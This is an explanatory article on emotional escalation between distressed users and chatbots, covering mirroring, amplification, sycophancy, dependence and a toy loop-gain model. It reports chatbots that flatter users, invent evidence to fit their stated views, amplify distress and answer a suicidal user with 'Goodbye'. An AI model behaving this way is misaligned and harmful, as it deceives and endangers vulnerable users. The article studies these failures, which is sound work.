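# Emotional escalation between distressed users and expressive chatbots, and liability for the harm that follows

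## What is emotional escalation between a user and a chatbot?

Emotional escalation between a user and a chatbot occurs when a distressed person and the chatbot make each other's messages more intense. It can happen with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, an app that delivers psychological exercises, or a companion chatbot, which is designed or marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Psychiatrists and computer scientists study it, and lawsuits over users' deaths have brought it before courts and legislators. Many people could experience it. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* reports that nearly 19% of young people already use AI chatbots for mental health support.

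In an invented example of emotional escalation, a man who has moved to a new city writes to a chatbot on a Friday evening, "Everyone from work went out again without me. Feeling a bit lonely." The chatbot replies, "Now I feel lonely too, reading that. Another Friday on the outside." He writes back, "Yeah. Eight months here and I don't really have anyone." The chatbot answers, "Eight months of being invisible! That's heartbreaking, and I ache for you. They have no idea who they're shutting out. I see you, even if they don't." He replies, "I am invisible. It has always been like this and it won't change."

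Suppose he sends the same opening line to a different chatbot, which replies, "That does sound lonely, on a Friday especially. Is it mostly tonight, or has it been building?" He writes, "Building, I think. Eight months here and I don't really have anyone." The chatbot answers, "Eight months is a long time to go without someone to ring. You don't have to fix that tonight. Who would you enjoy hearing from this evening, here or back home?" He thinks about it and writes, "My sister, maybe. She's usually up."

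The first chatbot begins with emotional mirroring, which means that its reply takes on the emotion of the message it answers. The second chatbot's reply, "That does sound lonely", names the feeling without taking it on, though software that only counts emotion words would probably not tell the two apart. The first chatbot then moves to emotional amplification, which means that its reply is more emotionally intense than the message it answers. When he wrote that he didn't really have anyone, it used the words "invisible" and "heartbreaking". The first chatbot is also more expressive. Expressiveness is how much emotion a chatbot puts into its replies, through feeling words, declared affection, claims to feel ("I ache for you") and, if it speaks aloud, tone of voice.

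Affective escalation is a series of turns in which a user's distress and a chatbot's emotional language each intensify the other. The man repeats the chatbot's word "invisible", but as a permanent fact about his life. If he had written "Ha, it's not that bad" instead, the chatbot's reply would have been amplification without escalation.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step scale for rating how much a single reply amplifies a user's emotion. At the first step, the reply matches the user's intensity or falls slightly below it ("That sounds frustrating"). At the second, it uses a stronger feeling word than the user did. At the third, it brings in an injustice or catastrophe that the user had not mentioned, as in "You should be furious that they treated you so poorly." At the fourth, the chatbot declares its own shock or disgust and seems more upset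 than the user. "I ache for you" belongs somewhere near this step. Raters need to see the user's message to score a reply, because the same sentence can amplify a mild complaint but only match a furious one.

Escalation is hard to catch by checking messages one at a time. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that repeated emotional reinforcement can gradually raise distress without any toxic message, so a filter for toxic messages would miss it. Distress can also rise while the chatbot's tone stays the same. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes assistants that repeat a policy disclaimer word for word, or follow a stock phrase of sympathy with a generic answer, as the user grows more upset. This is a different kind of failure, because only the user's emotion is intensifying.

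### How a chatbot produces a reply

These chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, the model predicts the next fragment of text from the conversation so far, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Each prediction depends on everything already in the conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the chatbot has written "Eight months of being invisible!", its next reply is more likely to be in the same register than if it had written something calm.

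*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) shows how strongly a model's earlier replies can intensify the emotion in its later ones, though it studied expressed frustration and involved no distressed users. The researchers gave a model impossible puzzles, criticized its answers turn after turn, and scored the frustration in its replies. By the fifth turn, about 80% of replies scored 5 or higher. When the researchers blanked out the model's earlier replies and left only the criticism, the figure was about 14%. When they replaced the criticism with neutral prompts such as "Okay", frustration no longer rose from turn to turn. The rise therefore depended on outside pressure, and the model's earlier replies made it much steeper. Sadness may not build in the same way as frustration, but a model rereads its own earlier emotional replies in any long chat.

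A model trained only to predict text would imitate whatever text it learned from. Developers therefore train it further by having people rate sample replies and making the kinds of reply they rate highly more likely. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, identify a weakness in this method, which is that a thumbs-up is used as a proxy for what is good for the person over time, but being told you are right feels good at the moment of rating.

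Ordinary raters may not notice emotional escalation. Chi and colleagues had 94 US adults judge replies to distressed Reddit posts. Two clinically trained raters agreed in 30 instances that a reply endorsed or inflamed the poster's account, and the adults, by majority vote, caught 18 of them. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%, and the adults were judging replies to other people's troubles rather than their own. Still, training on ratings from people like these will not reliably penalise replies that side with the user too readily.

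The persona comes from a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that the user often never sees, and one line in it is enough to shift the replies. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer about 3,000 Reddit posts with no persona, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both personas produced more soothing replies than the default. The friend agreed more with the poster's reading of events and offered fewer alternatives to it, while the therapist did the reverse. These differences in agreement and perspective were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, and lay readers found the friend and therapist about equally helpful. The study covered only the first reply to each post.

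Many products also have a memory, a store of material from earlier sessions that the software adds to the text the model reads. The lonely man's chat the next Friday can then start with "invisible" already in that text, whereas without a memory it would start with nothing from earlier sessions.

Companion chatbots and general assistants can share all of this machinery, so the line between them is less firm than the marketing suggests. A Virginia commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds it "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to separate companion products from other chatbots that people use for companionship. Researchers still have reason to keep the categories apart. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* warns against applying evidence about one category to another, and a survey of people who chose the companion app Replika may say little about people who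 opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet.

### Why the warmth is there

People seek emotional support from chatbots. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, users described the chatbot as an empathic sounding board, somewhere to vent or try out ideas. The Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) valued its validation, which people in distress often need and struggle to find.

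Acknowledging a feeling is a normal part of how people support each other. Mirroring helps build trust and intimacy between humans, as Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) note in *Illusions of Intimacy*, and therapists depend on it. Therapists also use gentle questioning to loosen a rigid belief while keeping the person's trust, according to Hudon and Stip (2025) in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. Chatbots seem able to combine the two as well. In the replies that Chi and colleagues scored, more soothing tended to go with more reframing (offering another way to see the situation), so a designer who wants less escalation doesn't have to make the chatbot cold.

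Human friends get the balance wrong too. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people dwell on a problem together. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* lists its features: talking about problems at length, rehashing them, speculating about them, encouraging each other to keep going, and dwelling on the bad feelings.

Co-rumination has rewards, which is part of the difficulty. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with and what those talks were like, including whether they carried on after both pupils knew every detail. Pupils who co-ruminated more felt closer to their friends and also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression (standardised coefficients of 0.20 and 0.22). Pupils with more classmates to talk to had slightly fewer symptoms (−0.12).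 Talking about problems therefore seems fine, and perhaps protective, and the risk lies in how people do it.

Adults show something similar. Denson, Moulds and Grisham (2026) found in *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* that, among 495 UK residents, those who co-ruminated more were less lonely and happier in their relationships, but more anxious. They were not more depressed, and the effects were small. Neither survey can show which came first, since anxious people may seek out this kind of talk. There is some evidence that the talk itself worsens mood while it is going on, particularly when nobody shifts it towards solving the problem or thinking about something else (*Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*). In the invented exchange, the question about whom he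 would enjoy hearing from is such a shift.

*It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* treats co-rumination as a changing system to which each person contributes, and this is probably the closest human model of what happens with a chatbot. The fit is imperfect because a friend has problems of their own, gets bored and eventually has to sleep, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and has no reason to change the subject. But a company can change its chatbot's responses for every user at once, which is impossible with teenage friendships.

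### False beliefs, sycophancy and dependence

Escalation of feeling often arrives in company, and it helps to know what each companion looks like alone.

One is the reinforcement of false beliefs. "They have no idea who they're shutting out" assumes that the man's colleagues excluded him, when they may have thought he was busy. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's belief in this way. They simulated it with two copies of one OpenAI model, one playing a worker who had not received an invitation to lunch and the other playing the chatbot. Over 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side tended to lead to a more paranoid reply from the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to feed the paranoia, so the result shows that the loop can occur, but not how often. The loop increases conviction,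 which isn't always distressing. Someone who grows certain that he has made a great discovery may be elated. Grief can also escalate without any false belief.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic reply can be calm. A chatbot that says "You're right, they did it on purpose" in a level tone is being sycophantic if it has no way of knowing. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between how far a reply endorsed the user's account and how much it soothed. However, amplification tended to appear in the same replies as endorsement, so the two are harder to distinguish in real transcripts than their definitions suggest.

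Emotional dependence concerns the relationship more than any one conversation, and a person can come to depend on a chatbot that has only ever calmed them down. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) treats dependence as a continuum, much of it harmless, that becomes a problem when a person finds it hard to stop despite being harmed. In this account, dependence deepens as a person has fewer alternatives, so someone with nobody else to talk to may depend far more on the same chatbot.

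All of these effects can occur in one case because a single reply can contribute to each of them. The first chatbot's second message intensifies the man's feelings, sides with him, makes an unproven claim about his colleagues and presents the chatbot as the only one who understands him. Each effect then makes the others more likely. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) describes how this might happen in the most serious cases. Loneliness and anxiety lead a person to the chatbot, agreeable replies confirm a frightening explanation for those feelings, and isolation removes the people who would have offered a more ordinary one. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, based largely on press accounts and court documents.

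"AI psychosis" is the popular name for such cases. The reports behind it are anecdotal and, as Louie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note, emerged in the media and in legal disputes. The term is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, and Hudon and Stip use it strictly in that sense, without making a causal claim. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis", but add that "induced" does not assert a cause, and they list four conditions that the label may cover. A person may have a psychotic illness for which AI only supplies the theme. Stress connected with AI may trigger psychosis in someone already vulnerable. Flattery may strengthen an idea that never amounts to psychosis. Or the person may have psychosis rooted in a mood disorder, with AI in its content. Existing reports are not enough to distinguish these conditions reliably, so applying the label to a case does not establish whether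 feelings escalated in the conversation or whether the chatbot caused the illness.

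## Do chatbots mirror distress, and do they amplify it?

Mirroring, amplification and escalation require different measurements. Researchers can show mirroring by finding that sadder messages tend to get sadder replies. To show amplification, they need to compare the intensity of each reply with that of the message, and to show escalation, they also need to examine the user's next message. A study of more than 30,000 companion-chatbot conversations measured how closely replies followed messages, but described part of the result as escalation.

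### Screenshots from companion apps

Chu and colleagues collected posts from January 2022 to December 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. The posts included 39,554 screenshots of chats, which they converted to text with an image-reading model. Annotators checked 200 of the screenshots and found that about 90% of the extraction was correct.

The researchers then ran every message through an emotion classifier, a small language model trained on Reddit comments labeled by emotion. The classifier scores each emotion in a message from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues kept eight emotions: joy, love, optimism, surprise, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The score is the classifier's confidence that an emotion is present, which is not quite the same as the emotion's intensity. A mild "I'm sad" might score higher than a message that expresses deep sadness without naming it.

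The main test was a regression that predicts the emotion in a reply from the emotion in the message before it. For sadness the slope was 0.166, so if one message scores 0.5 higher for sadness than another, its reply will score about 0.08 higher on average. With a slope of 1, the reply would also score 0.5 higher. The regression gives each conversation its own baseline, so the slope isn't just a result of some conversations being gloomy throughout.

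| Emotion | Slope of reply on message | Chatbots' average score compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No clear difference |

All eight slopes are positive, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. (The paper's text gives the range as 0.089 to 0.333, but the slope it reports for surprise falls outside that range.) Replies followed joy about twice as closely as sadness and almost three times as closely as anger.

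The researchers also traced how each side's emotions changed during a conversation. A chatbot's emotional path was closer to its own user's than to a random user's. The chatbots on these apps were evidently responding to the user's mood, not just following a cheerful script.

### Does "escalation" fit?

Chu and colleagues suggest that chatbots do more than mirror users' emotions. They looked at how chatbots replied the first time a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5 in a conversation. For all eight emotions, these replies scored higher than the chatbots' usual replies. The researchers interpret this as "a tendency toward escalation rather than deflection".

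The problem is that the test compares each reply with the average chatbot reply rather than with the user's message. Suppose, using invented figures, that chatbot replies average 0.05 for sadness, and that a message scoring 0.90 gets a reply scoring 0.20. The test counts the reply as a rise because 0.20 is well above 0.05, even though the reply is far less sad than the message. The test would find escalation even in a chatbot that reduced every strong emotion by three quarters. It is again detecting mirroring, at the moments when users were most emotional.

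The slopes are also evidence against amplification of strong feeling. All of them are far below 1, so when a user becomes much sadder, the reply becomes only a little sadder. They don't rule out amplification of mild messages, because a slope doesn't include the chatbot's starting level, and the chatbots' average sadness was higher than the users'. Some of that sadness may just be sympathy, as in "That does sound lonely".

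Low slopes don't prove that chatbots calm people down, either. Random errors in classifying the users' messages shrink the estimated slope towards zero, so the true slope could be much higher than 0.166. Amplification may well have happened in some of these conversations, but this analysis can't show it.

Chu and colleagues didn't test whether a more emotional reply led to a more emotional next message from the user, which is the step that would turn amplification into escalation. They report that users became emotional first for seven of the eight emotions. But in conversations where a score first passed 0.5 at the second turn, the chatbot led more often for every emotion (for sadness, 1,118 chatbots to 528 users). Who speaks second in a screenshot depends on where the poster cropped it, so these counts are weak evidence either way.

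The screenshots are a biased sample because people post chats that are funny, shocking or touching, and the paper acknowledges that extreme exchanges are overrepresented. Many of the chats are also romantic or role-played, with the chatbot narrating smiles and blushes, so the "sadness" in a reply may belong to a fictional character. The posters may be unusual too. Of the links that shared members create between these forums and others in the study, 40.8% led to forums about mental health. The median conversation has five turns, or two to three exchanges, so most of the screenshots would be too short to contain a spiral even if spirals were common on these apps.

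The same study shows why an unemotional reply can be unsafe. The researchers repeated their regression with scores for harmful content, and the slope for self-harm was only 0.046, compared with 0.171 for violence and 0.209 for sexual content. On average, then, chatbots did not echo or escalate users' talk of self-harm. But in one of the paper's examples, a user writes that nobody would miss them and that they will try to end their life that night. The chatbot's entire reply is "Goodbye", which would hardly register as a problem on a measure of emotional mirroring.

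### Conversations that left people happier

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4, and 193 others wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each. The topics ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. After each conversation or entry, people rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Separate copies of GPT-4 rated the tone of the person's and the chatbot's messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

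GPT-4 mirrored its users, with a slope of 0.59. This slope isn't comparable to those from the screenshots, because Heffner and colleagues used a single scale from negative to positive and rated each side of a whole conversation at once, which removes much of the noise in individual messages.

The chatbot was also more positive than the user in 90% of cases. On the fitted line, the chatbot's tone is roughly 3.9 plus 0.59 times the user's, so a user whose messages rate 2 would typically get replies that rate about 5.1, and a user at 8 would get replies at about 8.6. Unhappy users got less cheerful replies than happy users did, but those replies were still far more positive than what the unhappy users had written. Because the chatbot mirrored users' tone but also shifted it upwards, a positive slope alone shows little about harm.

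Heffner and colleagues estimated cross-lagged effects to see which side was influencing the other. A cross-lagged effect is the link between one side's previous message and the other side's current message, after allowing for what the other side had written before. They found an effect of 0.35 in both directions. This means that if two users wrote equally gloomy messages and one got a reply one point more positive than the other's, that user's next message would tend to be 0.35 points more positive. The link between a side's current message and its own previous one was weaker, at 0.21 for users and 0.18 for the chatbot.

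"Effect" is too strong a word for what this method can show. Nobody varied the chatbot's tone at random, so something else could have lifted the tone of both sides, such as a story moving on to how things got better. Still, the estimates cover the step from the chatbot's reply to the user's next message, which the screenshot study lacked.

Users seem to take more of their tone from the chatbot when describing a low point than when describing a perfect day. Of the variation in users' tone that Heffner and colleagues' model could explain, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 46.1% on positive topics and 68.6% on negative ones. The influence was benign in this experiment because the chatbot was upbeat. A gloomier chatbot would presumably have lowered users' tone to a similar degree. Whether such an exchange spirals or settles depends on how strongly the user and the chatbot affect each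 other's tone.

On negative topics, users' tone rose by about 0.94 points with each exchange, while on positive topics it fell by about 0.37. People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics that both groups covered, and the gap was widest on the negative ones. Happiness also tended to be higher when people's own messages had come out more positive than a simple forecast predicted. (The forecast was neutral for the first message, and the tone of that first message for the rest.)

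Differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. The researchers assigned topics at random, but they seem to have recruited the groups separately. The chatbot group was older on average (44.8 against 37.2) and had a smaller share of women. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The gap remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and depression symptoms, and people's first messages to the chatbot, written before it had replied, matched the journal entries in length and tone.

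Chatbot users rated their happiness about five minutes after being asked to recall a painful event, while journal writers did so after about one minute, so some of the chatbot users' recovery might have happened without the chatbot. The participants were also survey-takers who had agreed to discuss set topics, a very different situation from that of someone who opens an app at night because they can't cope. Heffner and colleagues also caution that steering people towards positive content might distract them from working through the problem.

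GPT-4's behaviour in this experiment is close to what people said they wanted in an earlier study. *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2020) reports interviews from October 2019 with 18 people who had never used a chatbot dedicated to open-ended conversation. Interviewees wanted a chatbot to echo their happiness, but to respond to sadness and loneliness with compassion and interest. One hoped it would be "happy when you're happy and understanding when you're sad". When a user was angry, interviewees generally wanted the chatbot to disengage, and one suggested it threaten to turn itself off.

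Some developers at the time were training chatbots to match the emotion in a user's message as closely as possible. Svikhnushina and Pu concluded that chatbots should do this for positive emotions but not for negative ones. Their interviewees were imagining a product they had never used, so their answers are evidence only of what they hoped for.

### Scoring amplification directly

In *When Support Escalates Distress* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues scored amplification in replies from GPT-5.3, the default ChatGPT model in March 2026. They revised the paper later that year as *What Users Cannot See*, using the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and the four-step amplification scale. The revision changes what the study implies about amplification.

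In the first version, GPT-5.3 answered 1,500 posts from Reddit forums for venting and 1,500 from forums for advice. The researchers left out posts containing words such as "vent" or "advice", so the model had to infer the difference from the writing itself. Its replies to venting posts used more feeling words and had a more negative tone than its replies to requests for advice, by roughly half to two thirds of a standard deviation. This much newer model therefore also mirrored distress.

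The researchers also gave each reply an escalation score from 0 to 12, which was 0.55 points higher for venting posts. Comforting content increased more, by about 1.6 points on a scale of the same length. But a calm reply can still get a high escalation score, because the score is the sum of three ratings: how much the reply amplifies emotion, how far it treats the user's interpretation as fact, and how far it takes the user's side morally.

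*What Users Cannot See* reports amplification separately. Its judges are two models that wrote none of the replies, Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5. Each judge first labels whether a reply contains any amplification and, if it does, rates it on the four-step scale. The rating is based on the strongest passage, not the average, so one heated sentence sets the score for an otherwise calm reply.

Chi and colleagues found amplification in 18.6% of GPT-5.6's replies. The lowest level they counted as amplification includes replies that only matched the user's intensity, so the share that exceeded it could be smaller. Amplification did not differ reliably between the default, friend and therapist personas, so the friend persona's extra agreement with posters seems to have been more a matter of taking their side than of responding with more emotion.

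The 18.6% is a rough figure because amplification is hard to score. GPT-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max both rated the same nearly 9,000 replies under the older scoring rules. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.85 for taking the user's side morally but only 0.52 for amplification, the lowest of the six ratings. Raters can easily disagree about how upset someone was to begin with when they have only written messages to judge from.

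### What experts see and users miss

Lay readers and experts differ much more over escalation than over comfort. For the first version of the study, two researchers with expertise in psychology scored 20 replies, and their escalation scores agreed closely with GPT-5.3's (kappa 0.81). Sixty-eight lay readers also scored replies, but their escalation scores agreed much less with GPT-5.3's on replies written without a persona (0.22). On comforting content, lay readers (0.55) and experts (0.47) agreed with the model about equally well.

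The expert figure is based on only twenty replies. Lay readers seem somewhat more perceptive in the revised study, where they caught more than half of the cases that trained raters agreed on, but they missed many cases in both versions.

The data don't show that users prefer replies that escalate their distress. The 68 readers also rated how much they would want to receive each reply if they had written the post. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default, friend and therapist personas all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, with no significant differences, although the friend had the highest escalation scores and the therapist the lowest. For venting posts, readers rated the therapist's replies as slightly more helpful than the friend's (1.29 against 0.97), but this gap could easily be due to chance.

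So these readers were mostly indifferent to escalation, which is easier for a developer to deal with than a preference for it. A company could make replies less inflammatory without much fear that users would object. However, the readers were imagining themselves in a stranger's position, and someone who is furious at their own sister may feel differently about a chatbot that declines to join in.

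### What changes the answer

Researchers have found mirroring in companion apps from 2022 and 2023, in GPT-4 and in GPT-5.3, whether they used an emotion classifier, ratings of tone or counts of feeling words. This is enough evidence to treat mirroring as established. The findings on amplification are much less consistent.

Whether a chatbot mirrors or amplifies distress depends partly on the system. In the screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected, one companion character responds to an insult by screaming in rage, in capital letters. The GPT-4 chatbot that Heffner and colleagues used seems very unlikely to reply that way. It was instructed to facilitate a dialogue, and it stayed more positive than nearly everyone who talked to it.

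The prompt probably also matters. In the first version of the study by Chi and colleagues, the friend persona had instructions to be "unconditionally loving" and "always on my side", which comes close to asking for partisanship. The revised prompt described the model only as a close friend of the person who wrote the message, and this friend did not amplify more than the other personas.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.3 under the original prompts with GPT-5.6 under more evenly worded prompts, using the older escalation score for both. The friend's score exceeded the default's by 0.73 points in the first setup and 0.52 in the second, while the therapist's advantage shrank from 0.42 to 0.16. Every difference kept its direction, but because the model and the prompts changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the smaller gaps.

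There is least evidence about the effect of conversation length. The screenshots have a median of five turns, Heffner and colleagues' conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, and Chi and colleagues scored only first replies. Within those few exchanges, GPT-4 became more positive. The model in *Gemma Needs Help* expressed increasing frustration over five turns of criticism, so a chatbot's tone can drift in either direction even in a short conversation. None of these studies followed a distressed person through hours of conversation, as the chat logs of some people who came to serious harm do. A low rate of amplification in first replies is therefore weak evidence about replies much later in a conversation.

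## When does the exchange spiral, and when does it settle?

A chatbot can mirror distress without starting a spiral. Whether a spiral starts depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each round of message and reply multiplies a change in the user's mood. At a loop gain of 0.5, a two-point drop in mood shrinks to one point by the user's next message and soon fades, while at a loop gain above 1 the drop grows every round.

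### A minimal model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. The user's mood, u, and the tone of the chatbot's reply, c, both run from −5 (worst) to 5 (best).

c = b + r·u

next u = a + p·u + q·c

Two parameters describe the chatbot's behaviour, where r is how closely its reply follows the user's mood and b is the tone of its reply to a neutral message. A company can change both through training and the system prompt. The other parameters mostly describe the user. The parameter p is the share of a mood that lasts until the next message on its own, which would be high for someone who ruminates. The parameter q is how strongly the reply's tone affects the user, which is probably higher for someone who trusts the chatbot or has nobody else to talk to. The parameter a is whatever else affects the user's mood each round, such as an empty flat late at night.

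Putting the first equation into the second gives:

next u = (a + q·b) + (p + q·r)·u

The loop gain is therefore p + q·r. If mood drops by one point, p of that drop carries over directly and q·r returns through the chatbot's reply. Mood stops changing when it reaches the resting point, (a + q·b) / (1 − p − q·r).

Here are three conversations that start from a mood of −3, with a = −0.5:

| Conversation | p | q | r | b | Loop gain | Mood after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Where it ends |
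|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.61 | −1.8, −1.1, −0.6 | About 0.1 |
| Lingering | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.61 | −2.3, −1.9, −1.7 | About −1.3 |
| Spiralling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.14 | −3.9, −4.97, −5 | −5, the end of the scale |

The chatbot in the steadying conversation resembles GPT-4 in Heffner and colleagues' experiment, which followed users' tone but stayed more positive than they were. The chatbot in the lingering conversation differs only in lacking that positive lean, and the user recovers a little but stays unhappy. If the replies had no influence (q = 0), the same user would settle at about −0.8, so mirroring alone leaves him slightly worse off than replies that don't affect him.

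In the spiralling conversation, the chatbot never amplifies. For example, it answers a mood of −3 with a tone of −2.7. The user's mood still collapses because this user holds on to a bad mood and is easily moved by the reply. A chatbot that only mirrors (b = 0 and r no higher than 1) can produce a spiral when p and q add up to more than 1. A low rate of amplification therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for everyone.

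Even from a neutral mood of 0, the spiralling user reaches the bottom of the scale in the seventh round. The formula gives a resting point of about 3.6, but because the gain is above 1, mood moves away from that point, falling if it starts below and climbing if it starts above. The same loop could therefore also lead to elation.

Making the chatbot more positive or having it mirror the user less may not be enough by itself. If b rises to 1.5 in the spiralling conversation, the user takes 21 rounds to reach the bottom of the scale instead of three. If r falls to 0.6 instead, the gain drops to 0.96, but he still reaches the bottom in the sixth round because the resting point is now far off the scale. With both changes, his mood improves.

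The model represents mood as a single number, so it can't distinguish sadness from anger. It counts only the tone of a reply, so a suggestion to call a sister has no effect beyond sounding cheerful. Real users who are desperate may find cheerfulness insulting, and a more positive reply would then make them feel worse. The model's parameters also stay fixed, although a user who becomes attached to a chatbot may be moved more by each reply. Finally, the model doesn't allow for users ending the conversation.

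It also ignores the chatbot's own earlier replies, which made a large difference to expressed frustration in *Gemma Needs Help*. Suppose each reply also keeps a share, s, of the previous reply's tone. The loop then runs away if q·r is greater than (1 − p)(1 − s). For the steadying and lingering conversations, this happens once s exceeds 0.65. A loop that looks safe in single exchanges could therefore be unstable in a long chat.

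### How belief, attachment and isolation feed one another

Dohnány and colleagues' "bidirectional belief amplification" framework helps explain why some users might be so easily moved. It concerns beliefs more than moods and considers chatbots' tendencies together with human biases.

Chatbots tend to agree with users and to back down too readily when challenged. People give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already think (confirmation bias) and prefer reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning). A user can then mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. The chatbot's fluency makes this mistake easier, because people use a speaker's confidence to judge how much to believe, and a chatbot can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

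Chatbots also adapt their manner to each user, and companies give them human-like features. People already tend to anthropomorphize, or attribute feelings, intentions or consciousness to things that may not have them. Dohnány and colleagues describe validation as strengthening both the harmful belief, such as "my colleagues are against me", and the belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands. A user who feels understood is less likely to question the next reply.

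Someone who prefers the chatbot sees less of other people, who might have said that the colleagues probably just forgot. Loneliness then makes the person more likely to chat for longer and to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which completes the loop. In the first version of their paper, Dohnány et al. call the result an "echo chamber of one".

The weakest part of this account is the claim that attachment to a chatbot leads users to believe it. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to persuade. In one experiment they cite, on general knowledge, changes in people's beliefs were more closely related to how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than to how conscious they thought it was. A chatbot might therefore draw a user into a false belief even if he sees it only as a clever machine.

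The framework predicts greater risk for people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs from very little evidence. It also predicts greater risk for socially anxious people. They may prefer a companion that can't reject them and has no needs of its own, but this preference leaves them fewer chances to test their fears against real people. These predictions draw on what psychiatrists know about each condition, not on trials with chatbots.

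The paper's simulated chats between a worried worker and a chatbot test a small part of this account. Each chat lasted ten turns, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The same OpenAI model played both roles, and a separate copy of it rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Dohnány and colleagues then estimated cross-lagged effects, as Heffner and colleagues had done for tone. The effect was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

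If these figures are treated as slopes, like r and q in the minimal model, their product is only about 0.17, which is too small to cause a runaway loop alone. Whether the total gain passes 1 would then depend on how much of the user's paranoia persists by itself, which can't be measured with a simulated worker.

### Can agreement mislead a rational person?

Even careful thinkers may fall into such a loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated user who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

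In the running example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each round she says "dangerous" or "safe", with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, the chatbot instead reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make it up. The user believes that the chatbot is always impartial.

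Each report multiplies or divides her odds of "dangerous" by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more reports for "dangerous" than for "safe" to become 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. But if the chatbot is sycophantic, a few early reports for "dangerous" make her more likely to say "dangerous" next time, which brings more of the same reports.

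Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half did. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, ignoring the user's opinion, misled fewer users, so responding to that opinion did harm beyond that of the false information.

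The researchers also tested two remedies. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, so it could only choose which true report to pass on. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because selected truths can also mislead. The second gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and let her work out how sycophantic this one was. Her risk of spiraling fell much further, but it stayed above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she could detect the flattery more easily. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

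The uninformed user is "rational" only in the sense of reasoning perfectly from a false premise, that the chatbot is impartial. The result shows that good reasoning does not protect someone who is wrong about their source. It doesn't show how often real people spiral, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from users.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their chatbot generates examples as though the user's current guess were true, and the user treats those examples as independent evidence. They prove that each user becomes steadily surer of whatever they guessed first, even though the average belief across many users doesn't change. If 30% of users began by favouring a particular wrong answer, about 30% would still favour it at the end, but with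 much more confidence.

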